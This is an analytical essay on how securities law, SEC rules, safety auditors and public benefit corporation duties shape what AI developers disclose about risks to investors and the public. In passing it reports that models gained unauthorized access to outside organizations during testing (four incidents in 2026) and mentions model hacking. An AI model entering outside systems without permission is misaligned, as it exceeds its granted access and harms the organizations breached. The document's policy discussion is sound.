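In September 2025 the SEC announced it would no longer delay a public offering because the company's charter or bylaws required shareholders to arbitrate disputes. Its staff had resisted such clauses for years, and the investment firm Carlyle dropped one before its 2012 offering. Supporters argue that arbitration spares companies expensive class actions that mostly benefit lawyers. But under a typical clause, each shareholder must bring a separate claim, which is rarely worth the cost for someone who lost a few hundred dollars. Arbitration is also usually private, so the public would lose access to the complaints and rulings that often reveal more than the company's accounts.

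In 2025 Delaware amended its corporate law to require that charters and bylaws let shareholders sue in at least one Delaware court. Many lawyers think this rules out mandatory arbitration of securities claims for companies incorporated there, including Anthropic. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has no equivalent rule. SpaceX's charter and bylaws, which companies file as exhibits, would show whether it requires arbitration.

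Shareholders who catch an ordinary company in a lie can vote out its directors, but founder control removes that pressure. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. Anthropic warned that its governance structure may make it difficult for shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Investors can still sue, but the company or its insurer pays any settlement, so shareholders bear most of the cost and the people in control keep their positions.

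The SEC itself has also brought fewer cases. Its actions against public companies fell by about 30% in the year to September 2025, according to Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants it to concentrate on fraud that directly harms individual investors, and has long been skeptical of large corporate penalties because shareholders end up paying them. In February 2025 the agency created a unit for cyber and emerging technologies, whose priorities include public companies' fraudulent disclosures about cybersecurity. The SEC might therefore still pursue a lie about stolen model weights, but it seems less likely to pursue a misleading account of an alignment test.

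The wider government prefers to cooperate with AI developers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them when the White House announced its September accord with the industry. This preference does not change what the SEC may enforce or whether private investors can sue.

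### The safety auditors that six companies agreed to hire

That accord would add checkers who, unlike financial auditors, examine the models' safeguards. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of directors should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes any problems.

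In December the companies set a deadline of December 31 for each to set up its own safety monitoring team and engage an outside auditor, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding," and Duball reports that the administration announced no way to enforce them.

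These auditors could catch the false figure in the invented example, since they would presumably ask for the newest test of the filters. But Mascellino describes them as reporting to the committee of directors, and doesn't mention them reporting to investors or the public.

The title "auditor" may also suggest more independence than safety auditors will have. Financial auditors follow published standards, may not own shares in their clients, and face inspections by a public board that Congress created after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A listed company that replaces its financial auditor must file a current report, with a letter from the old auditor stating whether it agrees with the company's explanation. These rules don't apply to safety auditors. A developer could dismiss a safety auditor that found serious faults, and no SEC form would specifically require the developer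 to tell investors.

Some findings could still reach investors indirectly. Under the Alphabet and Facebook decisions, a company can hardly keep warning that a safeguard "may" fail once a safety auditor has told its directors that it has failed. If the company tells investors that an independent auditor has reviewed its models but omits a damning conclusion, that is a half-truth, and *Macquarie* still allows investors to sue over half-truths. Executives who received the audit would also find it harder to claim under Rule 10b-5 that they did not know.

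Directors would also face some legal pressure. Boeing's shareholders sued its board in Delaware for failing to oversee the safety of its planes. In 2021 a judge let the case proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. A developer with a safety committee avoids that criticism, but shareholders would have different grounds to sue if the committee received an alarming audit and did nothing.

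Developers may have trouble publishing a safety auditor's findings in a prospectus even if they want to. A company that quotes an expert's report there normally needs the expert's written consent, and Section 11 then makes the expert liable if the report is false. When Congress removed credit rating agencies' exemption in 2010, the agencies refused consent, which stalled new sales of some bonds until the SEC's staff let issuers leave the ratings out. Safety auditors would have even more reason to refuse, because they have fewer established methods and much less money than rating agencies.

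The annual reports due in early 2027 will be the first chance to see what the companies disclose. Alphabet and Meta usually file theirs around the start of February, within days of the deadline for the committees to meet, while Anthropic's and SpaceX's are due by the end of March. Readers can check whether each company names its auditor, describes which models and safeguards the auditor examined, and reports the auditor's findings. OpenAI made the same commitments but has no annual report to publish.

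## Harms that investors do not bear, and proposals to change the rules

Financial auditors, SEC staff and shareholders' lawyers check filings on behalf of people who might lose money on a company's securities. Most of the people an AI accident could hurt don't own any of those securities. A developer has to describe an accident in its filings only as far as it matters to investors, and a very large accident could do far less harm to investors than to everyone else.

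### An accident larger than the company

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm over the coming year. The expected harm is:

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose the value of their shares but do not owe the company's debts. Even if the victims took everything the developer had, the shareholders' expected loss would be:

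0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The other $90 billion would fall on victims, insurers and taxpayers. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. A company that could never pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. If a $30 billion precaution removed the risk, society would gain $70 billion on average, but the shareholders would be $20 billion worse off.

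Limited liability also affects what a filing can reveal. A 1% chance of losing the whole company is probably material, so the developer would have to warn investors about it. But once the damage passes $1 trillion, investors have nothing more to lose. The developer could therefore describe a $1 trillion accident and a $10 trillion accident in the same words, and readers could not tell which one its managers feared.

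Shareholders would lose the full $10 billion only if the accident made their shares worthless. They might lose much less if victims could not prove which model had harmed them, or if the law gave victims no claim.

### Investors who own shares in everything

Many people own a small piece of almost every listed company through index funds, so a catastrophe would also hurt their other investments. Suppose that $3 trillion of the harm that the developer could not pay for fell on other listed companies. The expected loss to investors who owned the whole market would be:

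0.01 × ($1 trillion + $3 trillion) = $40 billion

These investors would want the developer to spend $30 billion on the precaution. Madison Condon made a similar argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). A fund that owns the whole market could sensibly want an oil company to cut its emissions, even if that reduced the company's profits.

The argument is sound but limited. Diversified investors rarely decide how much a developer spends on safety. At Anthropic and Meta, founders whose wealth depends heavily on one company control most of the votes. Diversified investors may not favor caution anyway, because they also own the chipmakers and cloud companies that profit from rapid AI development. Item 105 requires a developer to disclose only what makes its own securities risky, not how its models could damage the rest of an investor's portfolio.

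That still leaves $60 billion of expected harm that would not reduce the value of any investor's portfolio. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-held shares, so harm to poorer people or people in other countries might hardly affect investors.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations, a legal form that allows their directors to consider these other people. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes all three developers promising to serve humanity.

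The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The law does not specify how much weight to give each interest.

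The people affected cannot enforce this duty because, by law, directors do not owe it to them. Only stockholders can sue, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. OpenAI is private, so its stockholders would need the full 2%, which would cost about $17 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

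Stockholders who can afford to sue will probably lose. Courts protect directors whose decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." In July 2026 a Delaware court applied this protection in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, had run short of money and accepted a deal that could give two lenders 85% of its shares. Stockholders complained that the directors had not searched properly for a better offer.

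The judge dismissed the case. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that stockholders who call a decision uninformed must give facts showing that the directors unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three interests, and these stockholders had addressed only the financial one. An Anthropic stockholder who thought the board had approved a dangerous release would therefore need evidence from inside the company of what the directors knew about the danger. Delaware lets stockholders inspect some corporate records, but it narrowed that right in 2025.

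The legal form does give directors more freedom. *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026) quotes the same decision as stating that directors of ordinary corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization." Anthropic's directors could approve or reject the $30 billion precaution with little fear of a successful lawsuit. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly."

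Anthropic added its Long-Term Benefit Trust for this reason. The company has written that the need for the trust comes from "the potential for extreme events," and that the trust could ensure leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks. But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that it still looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

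*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that both developers have a built-in conflict, because they raise billions from investors who want profit and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to sacrifice. The title refers to the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever left an independent board in charge of the company's social mission, and the board later sued Unilever. The paper focuses mainly on investors, but the public has a similar problem because it did not choose the guardians and cannot replace them.

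OpenAI made a firmer promise than the law requires. It became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and a nonprofit foundation appoints its board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they have a way to enforce this promise. Private individuals have found enforcement harder. In May 2026 a jury ruled against Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit purpose.

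A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI was a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the law is similar, until it quietly dropped the status in 2024. Since 2020, Delaware has allowed a company to do this by an ordinary charter amendment, unless its charter sets a stricter requirement.

### Testing a safety claim with a benefit report

Delaware's required statement to stockholders must include the board's objectives, the standards it has chosen for measuring progress, objective facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The statement could be a good test of safety claims, since risk factors contain no such measurements. But the board sets the standards and assesses its own company, and both outside certification and publication are optional.

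Anthropic went beyond the minimum by publishing its statement and promising a new one every year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals. The first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" (web page *Public Benefit Report*, 2026). This goal has no date or number attached, so nobody could show that Anthropic had missed it in a given year.

In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith," and offers examples of progress, such as cyberdefenders using Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws. Outsiders could check that figure, at least in part, but it measures a benefit of the model, not how often criminals used Claude to break into systems. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

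A stricter standard would be easy to write. For example, the board's objective could be that no model gains unauthorized access to an outside organization during testing. Based on the incidents it found in 2026, Anthropic would have missed that objective four times, and the next report would have to show whether the number had fallen.

The statement could also make claims in the prospectus more precise. Gadinis notes that the prospectus's founders' letter describes holding back the most capable model until safeguards were ready, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." The statement could give the length of the delay, the estimated revenue lost and the tests the safeguards had to pass. Because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, investors could sue under Rule 10b-5 if the company knowingly published false figures.

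OpenAI's first statement should be due by October 2027, two years after the restructuring, but the company does not have to publish it.

### Proposals for AI disclosure

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency, voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend guidance on AI disclosure (SEC Investor Advisory Committee, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*, 2025). Companies would have to define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their own operations and on consumers. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about board oversight of AI.

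The committee was thinking mostly of companies that use AI, such as airlines that set prices with it. It also kept the materiality standard, as freewritings.law explains, so a developer could still describe a $1 trillion accident and a $10 trillion accident in the same way. The part that would help most with safety would require a developer to disclose whether any directors were responsible for overseeing AI. The lack of a safety committee was one reason a judge let shareholders sue Boeing's board.

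The SEC's chairman rejected the idea the same day, saying in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (Atkins, 2025) that existing rules already cover any material effect of AI, and warning against new requirements "for every 'new thing' that affects a business." Anthropic's prospectus partly supports him, because the company described its models' hacking and its safety threshold without any AI rule requiring it to. But Alphabet and Meta omitted dangerous capabilities from their annual reports under the same general rules, so readers cannot compare the companies.

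Chakravorti wants Anthropic to write a second document, a "Public Risk Statement," about how its products could harm everyone else. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the harm and whether a remedy exists. Under his proposal, a company would have to explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Anthropic could include this information in its benefit report without waiting for a new law.

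Deciding which harms to attribute to which company would be harder. Chakravorti's examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm. Neither harm came from Claude, and a developer could fairly leave both out of its own statement, even if its models later caused the same kinds of harm through customers it knew little about.

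The European Union has enacted a version of this idea. Its sustainability reporting directive uses "double materiality," which requires a company to report both what affects its finances and its own significant effects on people and the environment, so the full $10 trillion in the example would count. But the directive has no specific standard for AI, and in December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in revenue.

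In *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), the American academic Ann Lipton proposed separating public disclosure from securities law, so that large companies would report to the public whether or not they sell shares to it. She thought advocates who presented every social concern as an investor concern were distorting both. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, suggested in 2023 that AI developers regularly disclose the measurements they use to manage their own models, much as companies report their finances under common accounting rules.

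Several bills would impose duties on AI companies directly:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in November 2025 that large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the totals.
- Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 that developers of the most advanced models submit them for government testing before release. The government would learn much more than the public.
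- Senator Jack Reed proposed in 2022 that very large private companies report to the SEC like public ones. One of his thresholds was a value of $700 million, and OpenAI's March valuation was more than 1,200 times that.

California has gone further than Congress. Besides requiring incident reports, SB 53 makes developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whether or not they are publicly traded, publish their safety frameworks. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This is the closest American equivalent to a securities fraud rule that protects the public, because the state doesn't have to show that any investor lost money. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. Only the state's attorney general can seek it.

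### Cost, secrets and expertise

Suppose the SEC required large developers to disclose which safety thresholds their models had reached, which safeguards had failed tests, and how often their models had entered outside systems without permission. The most obvious objection is cost. If the requirement covered every listed company, thousands with nothing to report would still have to pay lawyers to prepare the disclosure. It would cost very little for a handful of developers that already publish long reports on each model.

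Liability is a more serious drawback. A developer that could face a multibillion-dollar lawsuit over a test result might test less or stop publishing the detailed system cards it now writes voluntarily. The SEC could reduce some of this legal exposure by letting developers "furnish" the information instead of "filing" it, but that would make the information less reliable as evidence.

Developers would also object that test results reveal trade secrets. As a compromise, a filing could include an outside reviewer's opinion without the underlying evidence. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, publishing its own conclusion but not the evidence behind it.

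A precise account of how a safeguard failed could also help someone defeat it. The cybersecurity rule already allows companies to leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder their response to an attack. An AI rule could require a developer to report that a filter had failed and whether it had been fixed, but let the developer omit the prompts that defeated it.

The objection about the SEC's competence is harder to answer. Its staff are mainly lawyers, accountants and economists, and they could not judge whether a developer had tested for deception properly. The SEC faced the same difficulty with mining companies, and it requires a "qualified person," such as an experienced geologist, to support a company's estimates of its mineral reserves. But AI evaluators have few of the professional bodies and established methods that geologists have. A specialist agency could set the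 tests and leave the SEC to punish companies that lied about the results.

### What happened to the climate rule

The SEC's climate rule is the best recent test of whether a disclosure rule about harm to people other than investors can survive. The SEC proposed the rule in March 2022 and received more than 24,000 comment letters. On March 6, 2024, it adopted a much weaker version by three votes to two. The final rule dropped a requirement to count emissions from suppliers and customers, and it required large companies to report their own emissions only if these were material to investors, whatever their effect on the climate.

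Republican-led states and business groups still sued over the SEC's climate disclosure rule, arguing that Congress had never given the agency power over climate policy and that the rule forced companies to speak on a political controversy. In April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule while the courts considered it. In March 2025, under new leadership, the agency voted to stop defending it. The appeals court in St. Louis put the case on hold that September and told the SEC to reconsider the rule or defend it. In 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule, which no company ever had to report under.

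Atkins has also questioned the motives of the rule's supporters. According to Thomson Reuters, he accused accounting firms in December 2025 of backing rules that would bring them paid work checking the new disclosures. Critics could make the same complaint about AI evaluators who lobbied for mandatory safety audits.

An AI safety rule would have one advantage over the climate rule, because faults in a developer's models, its main product, are plainly relevant to its investors, whereas emissions were a side issue for many of the companies the climate rule covered. But in June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, which makes any ambitious new rule easier to challenge.

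Older disclosure rules suggest that a law requiring AI developers to publish facts, such as the number of break-ins, would be more likely to last than an SEC rule requiring them to call their own models dangerous. Congress itself ordered the mine safety disclosures that followed the Upper Big Branch explosion, and they remain in force. Congress also ordered companies to report whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of that rule but struck down the part that made companies state that their products had not been found "DRC conflict free," because it violated their freedom of speech.

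### The SEC's plans for shorter filings

For now the SEC is moving toward less disclosure. The number of companies listed in the United States has fallen from more than 8,000 in 1996 to about 4,000, and SEC Chairman Paul Atkins blames the cost of disclosure. In a December 2025 speech quoted in PLI's *Chairman Atkins' Speech*, he said interest groups, politicians and sometimes the SEC itself had "weaponized the disclosure regime" to advance social and political agendas.

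In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting more than 80% of public companies disclose less because of their size, though the largest AI developers would be unlikely to benefit. A second proposal that month, on share offerings, would affect those developers more. A newly listed company must normally report for a year before it can sell more shares with a short prospectus that refers readers to its other filings. The proposal would let almost any such company do this immediately. If Anthropic sold more shares next spring, readers might not get a second full prospectus to compare with the first.

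The SEC (2026) proposed its changes to executive pay disclosure on November 13. Companies now typically describe the pay of five or more executives. Under the proposal, they would usually cover only the chief executive and the finance chief, whom the SEC considers the most important to investors. Companies could then leave out a president or chief scientist whose bonus depended on safety. They would also have to discuss only three topics when explaining their pay policies, instead of a list of 15 examples.

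The rule change on shareholder proposals, put forward in September, would remove one way for outsiders to question a company's board. Under Rule 14a-8, a shareholder with as little as $2,000 of stock can have a proposal printed in the documents for the annual meeting. The board usually prints a reply arguing against it, and that reply must not be misleading. At Apple in 2024, a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 37% of the vote. Such proposals cannot pass at a company controlled by its founders, but the board still usually answers them in writing.

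Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* explains that the SEC would rescind this rule and leave the matter to the states, none of which requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals. Atkins argues that the SEC lacks the authority to regulate such proposals and that states should compete to attract companies. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already lets listed companies require shareholders to own $1 million or 3% of the shares before making a proposal. The SEC would also abolish the notices in which investors explain how they want others to vote. More than a dozen state treasurers objected that the changes would "diminish corporate transparency and accountability." The comment period ended on November 20.

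| SEC proposal | Main change | What readers of AI filings could lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company size | Most public companies could disclose less | Details from smaller developers, and from smaller companies that AI incidents harm |
| Share offerings | New companies could use a short prospectus immediately | A second full prospectus to compare with the first |
| Half-yearly reporting | One interim report a year could replace three | Two chances a year to spot new lawsuits and changed warnings |
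| Executive pay | Usually two named executives, down from about five | Evidence of whether other leaders' pay depends on safety |
| Shareholder proposals | No federal duty to print them | Boards' written answers to questions about AI |

The critics dispute the SEC's diagnosis. In a guest article for CFO, Sandy Peters of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, wrote that complaints about "disclosure overload" are old and that her organization challenged them in 2013. Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa linked the fall in public offerings partly to laws that made private fundraising easier. Companies raised almost $2.4 trillion under Regulation D in 2025, compared with $588 billion in 2009. On this view, restricting private fundraising would bring more companies under disclosure rules.

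Atkins could reasonably reply that even a thin annual report from OpenAI would tell the public more than it learns now, so shorter filings could be worth it if they persuaded the company to list. They probably would not, because the cost of preparing filings is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Altman's stated reason for waiting concerned safety work.

A broader change could matter even more for harm to outsiders. *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* discusses a suggestion from commenters that companies be free to omit anything Regulation S-K requires if it is not material. Some requirements, such as the one on pollution penalties, are useful because they apply to immaterial facts. A large company could then leave such cases out, and Congress or the SEC would find it harder to write a similar requirement for AI incidents.
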